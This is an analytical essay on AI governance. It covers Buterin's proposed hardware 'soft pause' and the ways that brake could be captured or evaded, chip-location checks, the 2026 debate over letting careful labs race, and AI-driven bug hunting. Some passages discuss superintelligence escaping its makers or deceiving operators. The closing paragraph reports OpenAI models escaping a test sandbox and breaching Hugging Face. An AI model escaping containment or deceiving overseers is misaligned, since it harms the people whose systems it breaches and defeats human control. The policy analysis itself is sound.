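4. In an emergency, one or more of the bodies stop signing, and the world's available compute falls by 90 to 99 per cent. The pause is meant to last one or two years.

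Each body signs with a secret key. The component holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. The message could be as short as the number of the week, and it names no device, so the same three signatures work for every machine in the world. This makes the pause all-or-nothing, since an army can't get permission to run its own chips without everyone else's being permitted too.

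In other designs, the signed message does name the device. The operating licence in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) could include a chip's identity and an expiry date, so a regulator could refuse to renew one company's licences while still renewing its competitor's. Naming the chip adds only a line of text to the message, but without it the signers can't choose whom to stop.

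The three bodies could still cheat together by signing in secret during a pause and giving the signatures to one favoured data centre. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record from which anyone could copy them.

Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. He expects it to remain useful as AI changes, since the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations. He thinks a 10- to 100-fold cut in compute could decide whether people win a fast fight against a runaway AI. Because he aims to cut 90 to 99 per cent of compute rather than all of it, nobody would have to put kill switches in laptops or force small countries to comply. He also counts the nuisance of fetching a weekly signature as an advantage, because it would make people resist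 extending the scheme to their own computers.

The pause would last a year or two, and Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That is probably too optimistic for work that needs a lot of compute, because the pause would also stop the data centres that people use to design vaccines or repair software. Meta's Muse would lose most of its capacity. A model downloaded to a home computer would keep working, so people who relied on personal hardware would keep their defences.

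In December 2025 Buterin used similar reasoning against US senator Bernie Sanders, who had called for a halt to large AI data centres. Buterin objected that a halt could hurt smaller and decentralized projects, according to Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres* (2025). Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that he preferred to prepare the 90 to 99 per cent cut.

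### Three signatures or two

If all three bodies must sign, any one of them can stop all the hardware by refusing, and none can keep a friend's hardware running after another has refused. If only two signatures are needed, two bodies must refuse before the hardware stops. This prevents more needless shutdowns, but it also makes the brake more likely to fail in a real emergency.

Suppose each body has a 1 per cent chance per year of wrongly refusing to sign, perhaps because of a political quarrel or a cyberattack. In a real emergency, each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly signing. If the three err independently, the results are as follows.

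| | All three must sign | Two of three must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to stop the hardware | One | Two |
| Chance of a needless stop within ten years | 26% | At most 0.3% |
| Chance of failing to stop in a real emergency | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| The same chance if one signer has sold out to a company that wants to keep going | 4% | 36% |

Requiring all three signatures adds about 26 percentage points to the risk of a needless stop over ten years and lowers the risk of missing an emergency by about 10 points. If one emergency is certain in that time, the stricter rule is better when missing it would be at least 2.7 times as bad as stopping needlessly. If the chance of an emergency is 10 per cent, missing it has to be about 27 times as bad. Someone who thinks the emergency could end in human extinction will easily accept that ratio, so Buterin's choice makes sense given his fears.

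Someone who captures a signer could also use it to stop the hardware. A country with 2 per cent of the world's compute would lose little from a pause that also stopped its rivals' 98 per cent, and under Buterin's rule it would need to control only one of the three bodies. Poland had a similar problem from the mid-seventeenth century, when any member of its parliament could end a session and void its laws. Foreign powers bribed members to do so, and the state became nearly impossible to govern. If two of three signatures were enough to keep the hardware running, a country seeking a pause would have to control two bodies.

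### If a tenth of the chips keep running

Buterin aims for a 90 to 99 per cent cut in compute because he expects some hardware to escape the pause. If a tenth of the world's industrial compute lacks the component, the pause cuts the total by 90 per cent and meets his lower target. Nobody gains on anyone else if everyone has a similar share of the exempt chips, but if one military owns all of them, its share of the industrial compute still running rises from 10 per cent to 100 per cent. If that military also controls a signer, it can start the pause itself.

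The two ends of Buterin's range, cuts of 90 and 99 per cent, would also have very different effects. Suppose a training run would take a fifth of the world's compute for three months. A group that controlled all the remaining compute could finish it in six months after a 90 per cent cut, but would need five years after a 99 per cent cut. Better algorithms would shorten both times. If they reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, two years of progress would nearly offset a 90 per cent cut, although researchers would probably progress more slowly with less hardware for their experiments.

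A pause would also miss chips that people already own. Suppose every new industrial chip has the component, the world's compute doubles each year, and nobody retires an old chip. A pause could then cut available compute by 90 per cent after a little over three years and by 99 per cent after nearly seven. In Buterin's five-year scenario, the cut would be about 97 per cent, but only if manufacturers had started fitting the component at once.

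Buterin calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because a laptop can probably do whatever a supercomputer could do five years earlier. Five years looks too short for training a model from scratch. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips has at least a million times the computing power of a laptop, so hardware and algorithms together would have to improve about sixteenfold every year to close the gap. Five years is more plausible for running a finished model, which takes far less compute than training one. Once a dangerous model can run on a laptop, a pause that exempts laptops no longer helps.

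### Who appoints the signers, and how a pause ends

Buterin doesn't name the signing bodies or say who would appoint their leaders or hear appeals against them. The World Health Organization is one possible non-military signer, although he thinks it was too slow over Covid. A slow signer would matter less under his rule, since either of the others could stop the hardware without waiting for it. But if governments chose the signers, the most powerful governments would try to choose people who would never refuse to sign.

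Most international bodies leave things as they are when they can't agree, but a body that missed its weekly deadline here, perhaps because of a strike or a lost key, would switch off most of the world's AI. The bodies would need a way to replace keys, and whoever controlled the replacement would have as much power as a signer. They would also need signatures that nobody can forge, which is harder to take for granted after AI companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography in late 2026.

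Nothing in the mechanism ends a pause after one or two years. All three bodies have to sign before the hardware can restart, so the last one to agree determines when the pause ends. If each independently has a 70 per cent chance of being ready after a year, the chance that all three are ready is only 34 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for at least two. Manufacturers could add a timer that restarts the hardware after two years without the signatures. That would prevent a permanent shutdown, but someone with a dangerous AI could then just wait for the restart.

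The soft pause would create a central authority with one narrow power. Three bodies could impose a decision on every government and company with industrial AI hardware, which no institution can do today. They couldn't watch people, as the officers in Bostrom's Panopticon do, or choose whom to switch off. Under Buterin's proposal, the hardware runs only if all three sign, so any one of them could stop it. A body could use that power as leverage, for instance by refusing to sign until AI companies paid it a tax or followed its rules on speech. Keeping the power narrow in practice would take a charter and someone able to enforce it.

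Buterin defends the pause partly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to race to a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control. If people need limits, he would rather put them on everyone equally and do the hard work of cooperating. Coinlive reports that one critic called the pause naive without military enforcement, "which clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that it would be daunting, but said nearly every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

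The critic has a point about countries that refuse to join. A few companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so governments might be able to add the component at a small number of factories. But Buterin's plan then depends on chipmaking staying concentrated, and China has its own chip designers and factories. If other countries joined without China, China would have the only industrial hardware that nobody could switch off.

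### What engineers can build now

Researchers know much more about finding chips than about stopping them safely. One way to find a chip is to time its reply to a message that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

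In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviews Jacob Feldgoise, who assessed five kinds of location check with colleagues at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still says that pings have serious limitations. If a check relies on a chip's secret key, a thief might extract the key and have another device answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves open whether current chips could withstand such an attack.

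Tech Policy Press published a more sceptical argument that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale and that a chip's location means little without context, because a chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to basing export controls on location, but it matters less for Buterin's signatures. A chip with a working component would stop without them, wherever it was and whoever was using it.

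Keeping a determined owner from disabling the component is harder. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists offline licensing as a promising tool, and an operator could carry the renewed licence into a disconnected data centre on a physical drive. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that, for chips already in use, licences enforced by the chip's built-in software are very unlikely to be secure against states. Security cameras could help by recording tampering, but someone would have to get into the building to install them.

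New chips could be built for the purpose, but controls on the chip itself face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges", according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors would also have to find the world's chip factories, and perhaps its older AI clusters, before they could rely on such chips. These assessments are much more pessimistic than those of location checks, and they concern the states that Buterin most wants to include.

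American lawmakers have mostly pursued tracking. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman and former physicist who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

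By mid-November 2026 the bill was part of the negotiations over the annual defence bill, with a final text expected in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version allows "periodic" inspections, which needn't be a surprise, so an owner could move smuggled chips out before the inspectors arrived. That version also gives the government up to a year after enactment to require the first security mechanisms.

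On 30 November, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the chips' identity and location. The tool estimates location partly from signal delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026) and supplies records for the US Commerce Department's audits (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. By comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

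Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with the company's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he had come to recognize that no company could stop smuggling alone.

*英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Fleet Intelligence is not a remote off switch and that Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. The requirement also treats American and foreign cloud companies differently, whereas Buterin wants the same limits for everyone. Foster's next bill, planned for 2027, would come closer to a brake by requiring advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which a system would check before a chip could connect. In his earlier plans,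 as Reuters described them, chips without a proper licence under US export controls would not start up. If Washington issued those licences chip by chip, it could switch off its rivals' chips and leave its own military's running.

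## The 2026 dispute over letting careful companies lead

The soft pause depends on governments agreeing to it, and they may not. In *Against SURA*, posted on 31 October 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that people who fear superintelligence should prepare for that possibility by keeping the most careful AI companies ahead of the rest. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) replied on 28 November that this strategy made him very uncomfortable. He had only medium confidence in his own view, and thought anyone more confident than that about the future of AI was "totally crazy".

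Both men take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, so they disagree mostly about who should hold a dangerous technology, whereas LeCun and Amodei disagreed largely about whether the technology is dangerous at all.

### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause in AI development. The name comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. In it, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which is like nuclear deterrence but with computers as the targets. Alexander uses "Plan A" more loosely, for any plan that works towards a global pause.

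Plan C is for a world in which no such pause comes. It relies on companies that Alexander calls "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious problem. Buterin summarizes it in four steps:

1. The careful companies race to widen their lead over the others.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. By then there may be only one of them.
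3. They put all their effort into aligning one AI with human values.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up.

SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a name Alexander coined for a position he rejects. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under this definition, careful companies must stop even if they expect others to carry on. Worried employees must quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their company is better than its competitors. Worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever their rivals do. Alexander objects that SURA has no plan for what happens if the race continues.

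### Why Alexander wants Plan C at full strength

Alexander thinks people should try for Plan A but that it will probably fail, which means many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C. Suppose Plan A has a 20 per cent chance of happening and would then end well 90 per cent of the time, and that Plan C happens otherwise and would end well half the time. The chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 58 per cent, and more than two-thirds of that comes from Plan C. If a campaign of resignations raised the chance of Plan A to 30 per cent but cut Plan C's success rate from 50 per cent to below about 44, it would do more harm than good.

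He thinks SURA would do this kind of damage. Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and ways to verify an agreement, whereas Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. A company might have 1,000 employees, 300 of them worried about catastrophe. If 200 of those 300 resign and the company replaces them with people who aren't worried, the worried share falls from 30 per cent to 10, and the company carries on with fewer people inside to object.

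According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only if one accepts some combination of four claims: alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; racing is wrong in itself; racing uses up valuable time; and resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false. He agrees that Plan C is important, and calls this Alexander's strongest point, but he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. He also thinks Alexander moves too quickly from what would happen if everybody quit to what happens when a few people do. This last objection seems right, since one prominent researcher who leaves with a public warning barely changes who works at the company but may alarm many people outside it.

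The economics blogger Decker (2026) gives Alexander firmer support in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, though Decker says his views are independent. He argues that safety takes money and time, so a company with a lead and some market power is better able to monitor its training closely, or to wait when something looks risky. If the leaders paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and everybody would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so he thinks a pause in 2026 would waste the lead.

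Decker adds that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause until it is solved would be permanent. This is also a problem for Plan C. If no test can show the leading company that its AI is safe, the company will decide when to release it based on how close its rivals are.

The "last possible moment" is also hard to identify. Suppose the leader expects careless rivals to catch up in three months, with a standard deviation of one month. If it waits the full three months, it has an even chance of being too late. To reduce that chance to about 2 per cent, it has to release after one month, giving up two-thirds of its expected lead because of uncertainty alone.

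### If everyone who feels sure did the same

Buterin judges Plan C by the principle that people should treat each other in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He learned it from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s and traces it to the Golden Rule and Kant. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander called honest debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric because it works equally well for anyone. A lead in AI is also symmetric, because more chips speed up a foolish company as much as a wise one.

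Buterin thinks that in many conflicts, both sides have good reason to believe they are right. His example is the "block size war" in Bitcoin, a long dispute over how much data the network should handle at once. Someone who shows opponents no mercy in such a conflict may destroy something as valuable as what they are defending.

If five companies apply this principle under Plan C and race because each believes itself the most careful, at least four are wrong, and none can easily tell whether it is one of the four. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin expects such labs to start treating faster work or weaker safeguards at other labs as threats, even if they all say they are protecting the public. Their race would endanger the pause they were supposed to agree on in step two.

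Buterin also compares Alexander's Plan C with a post by the technology entrepreneur Suhail, which he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". Plan C is much more thoughtful in tone, but Buterin thinks both amount to the same argument, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

For someone in Brazil or Nigeria, the comparison is fair as far as authority goes, because in both cases a few people they didn't choose get superintelligence first. Buterin recalls that in the nineteenth century, countries outside Europe quickly learned what it meant to face industrialized opponents without being industrialized themselves. But the plans differ in how likely they are to end in an accident. Although neither company has asked Brazilians for consent, one that stops for two months to work on alignment is safer for them than one that doesn't.

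Buterin attributes the change to Bay Area AI circles moving from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, large-coalition thinkers look for arrangements that even opponents could accept, while small-coalition thinkers look for a trusted group and help it win. EconoTimes reports that he contrasts the current argument over which company or country should control AI with older ideals such as open-source software and internet protocols that anyone may use. He thinks the pressure to protect a lead rewards secrecy and ever narrower ideas of who can be trusted.

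The small coalition might still share what it gained. However, according to EconoTimes, Buterin objects that the big labs' redistribution plans focus on their own countries and give people elsewhere no enforceable claim. Plan C does not remedy this, because it ends when the company releases the AI.

### When rivals race anyway

Alexander answered on X that his first choice was a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second a pause among the most careful companies. Pace (2026) quotes part of this reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he rejects the idea that people who have tried hard for a bargain and failed should press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil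 despite his low opinion of both American parties, and he stays on X although he wishes nobody used it.

These analogies are good arguments against the view that nobody should ever take part in something bad. They are weaker for superintelligence because they leave out its most unusual feature, which is that it might escape the company that built it. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, does little damage if the country that builds it never fires it. If a superintelligence could escape, the careful company is adding to the danger as well as trying to limit it.

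Pace's own analogies include this feature. In one, Mexican drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens' group or arrest it too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is secretly building enough weapons to blackmail the world, and another races to build that many first.

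Pace's militia analogy puts the reader in the position of a government that can stop both militias, and most people would want to. But Plan C is for a world where no such authority exists, and Alexander's analogies assume that nobody can make the other side stop. In Pace's last analogy, which doesn't need a government, an employee's company gives up safety research to build a doomsday device, because its people are more upstanding than the competition, and the employee has to decide whether to stay.

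Whether a careful company should stop depends largely on two things: how much safer it is than its rivals, and how likely they are to follow it. Let *r* be the chance of catastrophe if a careless company leads, *c* the chance if the careful one leads, and *p* the chance if everyone stops. Let *q* be the chance that the others stop because the careful company does. Stopping then carries a risk of

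*qp* + (1 − *q*)*r*

and racing carries a risk of *c*. Stopping is safer when *q* is greater than (*r* − *c*)/(*r* − *p*). The table takes *r* as 60 per cent and *p* as 10 per cent, which are illustrations and not estimates.

| Risk if the careful company leads | Chance of others following that justifies stopping for good | Chance that justifies stopping and resuming if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
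| 20% | 80% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 11% |
| 55% | 10% | 10% |

Alexander is right that if the careful company is much safer than the others, it should stop for good only when it is fairly sure they will follow. If it is only slightly safer, even a modest chance that they will follow is enough. The formula leaves out the possibility that governments agree on a pause while the company is still racing, which would favour Alexander's view. It also leaves out the possibility that the company's progress speeds up everyone else, which would favour his critics' view.

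The last column covers a pause that the company would end if nobody followed. The AI safety researcher Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, accuses Alexander of neglecting this option. The company would stop its frontier training, or all its capabilities research, and move the staff to alignment and products. The table assumes that a failed attempt adds five percentage points to the risk because the company loses part of its lead. A company that would face a 40 per cent risk by racing then needs only a 14 per cent chance that others will follow, compared with 40 per cent for stopping permanently.

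A temporary pause by one company would probably persuade fewer rivals than a permanent one, because they could wait for it to end. But it is easier to start than a joint pause, because the company can define it to suit its own teams. Irving doubts Alexander's view that companies would more readily promise to stop if others did. Companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing, which they tend not to do.

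Buterin's principle doesn't rule out Plan C when rivals race anyway, because the result of applying it depends on whom "everyone" includes. If every AI developer followed SURA, there would be a global pause, but if only the worried ones did, the least worried would be left in charge. A developer could instead follow the rule "stop if the others stop, and be willing to go first", which works well if everyone adopts it and has a smaller downside than SURA if they don't.

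The principle does weaken the confidence that Plan C needs. Each company has to estimate its own *c*, and nearly all will think it is low. A company that puts its risk at 20 per cent when the true figure is 50 would refuse to stop unless it was 80 per cent confident of being followed, when 20 per cent confidence should have been enough. Outside auditors could correct some of this error, but the plan would then no longer rest on the company's judgement of itself.

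How much losing a lead harms a company also depends on how AI improves. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose an AI's growth rate is proportional to its current ability. A company that starts 10 per cent ahead will be 11 times as capable as its rival by the time the rival has improved tenfold. Growth like that would make a pause much more damaging to the careful company. It would also give that company the kind of dominance over everyone else that Buterin fears.

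### Open-weight labs as pursuers

The time available for Plan C is limited to the leader's head start, and some of the leader's closest competitors are open-weight labs in China. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed ones, so the three-month example above is plausible. Supporters of Plan C therefore have a reason to slow these labs down.

Buterin sympathizes with the open-weight labs. He finds it hard to take seriously the term "distillation attackers", a pejorative for labs that train their models on the outputs of closed ones. EconoTimes reports that he doesn't think one label fits all open-weight labs, and that he argues published weights reduce the closed companies' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. Countries that would otherwise depend on a few firms also get an alternative.

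This is a good reason to want such labs to exist, but a poor answer to someone who expects the next model to be able to end civilization, because publishing that model would remove whatever time was left for alignment. Buterin's principle also counts against open release in that case, because if every developer who feels sure that its model is safe publishes the weights, the most overconfident developer decides for everybody.

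In early December 2026, after AI had contributed to advances against existing cryptography, companies and the US government were urging a rapid switch to newer cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, wrote that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. This supports part of Alexander's case, since even a few months' lead can give defenders a warning, but it doesn't show that a lead would be long enough to align a superintelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to discuss pacing the most advanced models, which is some sign that the leading companies might use a lead together.

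### Splitting the weights between countries

Buterin also considered what he would propose if he had the same ethics but worried more about superintelligence and open weights. He would create a "transparent sandbox" that physically splits a model's weights across jurisdictions. EconoTimes reports that this is meant to make it harder for one organization to control the complete set. He would combine it with cryptographic checks, cross-border oversight and wider access to defences.

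One country could hold the first half of a model's layers, the stages through which it processes text, and another country the second half. They would pass intermediate results back and forth. Neither could run the model without the other, so either could stop it. If the two sites are 6,000 kilometres apart, a signal in optical fibre takes about 30 milliseconds each way. The model writes one token (a word or part of one) per round trip, so a single conversation could produce at most about 17 tokens a second. That is slow but usable, and the sites could handle many conversations at once. Training a model this way would be much harder, because the sites would have to exchange far more data.

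The split protects people only if no complete copy survives. If one company trained the model in its own data centre, it once had all the weights, and inspectors would have to check that it hadn't kept them. The holder of one half might also try to train a replacement for the other, using the results that pass between the halves.

Buterin's alternative, splitting the weights, also requires trust. Under Plan C, the world must trust one company, or a few, to be both competent and benevolent. With split weights, it must trust that the holders won't all collude and that the inspectors can do their job. This requires less trust if the holders are real rivals, but not much less if they all depend on the same government for protection. Both plans also require trust in the AI. According to EconoTimes, Buterin objects that Plan C assumes people can align a powerful system and keep control of it in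 a race. But splitting a model doesn't align it, and an AI that deceived one operator might also deceive several.

The split also doesn't stop anyone else from training a complete model of their own. Preventing that would require an agreement between countries, with inspections, which would be a version of Plan A. Alexander can fairly say that Buterin has described a better way to run a world in which countries cooperate, but that Plan C is meant for a world without that cooperation.

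The two ideas can be combined, though. A careful company that is ahead could place parts of its model in several countries without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It would lose some speed, and its own government might forbid the transfer. But the coalition would be larger, and people outside the company would have real power to stop it.

The holders of the split weights would also have a say in what the superintelligence was for. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz asks how far the AI labs' plans amount to their AIs taking over the world for good reasons. Under Plan C, the leading company could decide alone whether to allow such a takeover. With split weights, the holders would have to agree before any of them could run the model.

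## Software security in 2026 as a test of wide access

Zuckerberg and Buterin both predict that software will become safer if enough people have capable AI. Zuckerberg imagines everyone's agents hardening every system, and the cyber part of d/acc depends on defenders closing flaws before attackers can use them. By 2026 AI models were good enough at finding flaws to test the prediction. Anthropic gave its strongest model only to selected defenders, while other researchers searched for flaws with the models they could get.

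### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted approach on 7 April. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release, to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It said such models could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and it expected less careful developers to have equally capable models soon. The partners were supposed to use the head start to fix flaws.

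The model did find flaws that people had missed. One had been there for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programs' maintainers have fixed both flaws.

Most of the other flaws are still waiting. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for open-source software, which on 2 November stood as follows.

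| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models listed it as a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| Anthropic reported it to the maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| The maintainers released a fix | 629 |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, found 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws and another 4,866 reported but not fixed. That is a repair rate of about 4 per cent, compared with 12 per cent on Anthropic's figures. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 fixed flaws includes all those for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic, while the 217 are only those labelled "fixed" in the ledger. He also points out that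 VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities.

The larger number is probably closer to the truth. VulnCheck emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But Anthropic's own total rose by 208 in about the same time, from the 421 that VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity quoted in September, so the labels seem to lag behind the repairs. Even so, seven out of eight reported flaws had no released fix. At 104 fixes a month, maintainers would need more than three and a half years to fix the rest, although some of those reports will turn out to need no fix.

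Checking is slow because the model often misjudges how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Anthropic describes human review as the bottleneck. It was already sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, and in October it added OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request scans and check the findings themselves. Both practices shift the checking from Anthropic's reviewers to maintainers, who are often volunteers.

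Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Stenberg had assessed most of the first 34 by early November. Nineteen were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Cornelißen reports that curl now accepts low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of the "avalanche" from all sources. Maintainers normally discuss flaws in private until they have a fix, so the number of reports has already reduced the secrecy that protects curl's users.

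Large companies have done better with their own code. Anthropic reported that by May, Palo Alto Networks had issued a release with more than five times its usual number of patches, and Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws they found, not flaws they fixed.

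According to Anthropic, as reported by CyberScoop, business customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in seven months of Glasswing reports. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but a company repairing its own program also has paid engineers and doesn't need to persuade a stranger that the problem is real. Who had to fix the flaws seems to have mattered more than whether the model was secret. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

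### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had named PHP2Shell. The flaws could let a stranger take control of a web server.

*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) is based on a statement by the PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the language. An outside audit had already found one of the flaws in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking websites, making them easier to overload or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody knew of a way to use the flaw to take over a server, so work on it stalled and restarted for months.

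Then researchers scanned PHP with AI services from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August someone at the security company Calif reported both flaws, which OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits also found. The reports showed how dangerous the problem was, and the foundation released a fix 71 days later.

This is good evidence for letting many people look for flaws. PHP's developers had known about one flaw for two years, and they acted because outsiders proved it was serious. PHP didn't have to be on one company's list of critical software to get that proof. However, the outsiders were professional security teams who reported their findings privately, a much narrower group than everyone with a superintelligent agent.

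The secrecy failed in the last few days before the announcement. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly posted a video of its attack working. Copies kept circulating after it took the video down. The foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. It also says that Chainguard, a company with an advance copy of the fix, released it early, so attackers could study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Bostrom's point about secrets applies here, because each extra team that finds a flaw makes a repair more likely but could also leak it.

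*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, with mass activity soon after the release. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that this was a precaution and doesn't mean the sites had been hacked. The headline of *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the exploit as ravaging servers, but *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers and no mass exploitation by 26 October. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still asked whether the industry had overreacted. That is hard to settle because a prevented disaster and a false alarm look much the same afterwards.

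Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might not receive a patch. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 per cent, ran old versions that the developers no longer repair. Only 85,000, less than 2 per cent, ran the newest releases available before the emergency.

The publishing software WordPress handled installation differently when it had a critical flaw of its own in July. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) reports that WordPress forced automatic updates onto affected sites, so their owners didn't have to do anything. For millions of small websites, that is probably the best protection there is. It also means one central organization can change the software on other people's machines without asking, the sort of power decentralists worry about. Wordfence, which sells a firewall for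 WordPress, protected paying customers on the day of the release and scheduled the same protection for free users 30 days later.

### What happened at Hugging Face

In his August essay for Meta, Zuckerberg writes that companies dealing with incidents like the one at Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities.

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The company did not know at first which model was responsible. On 21 July OpenAI said that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain them, and carried out the breach (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

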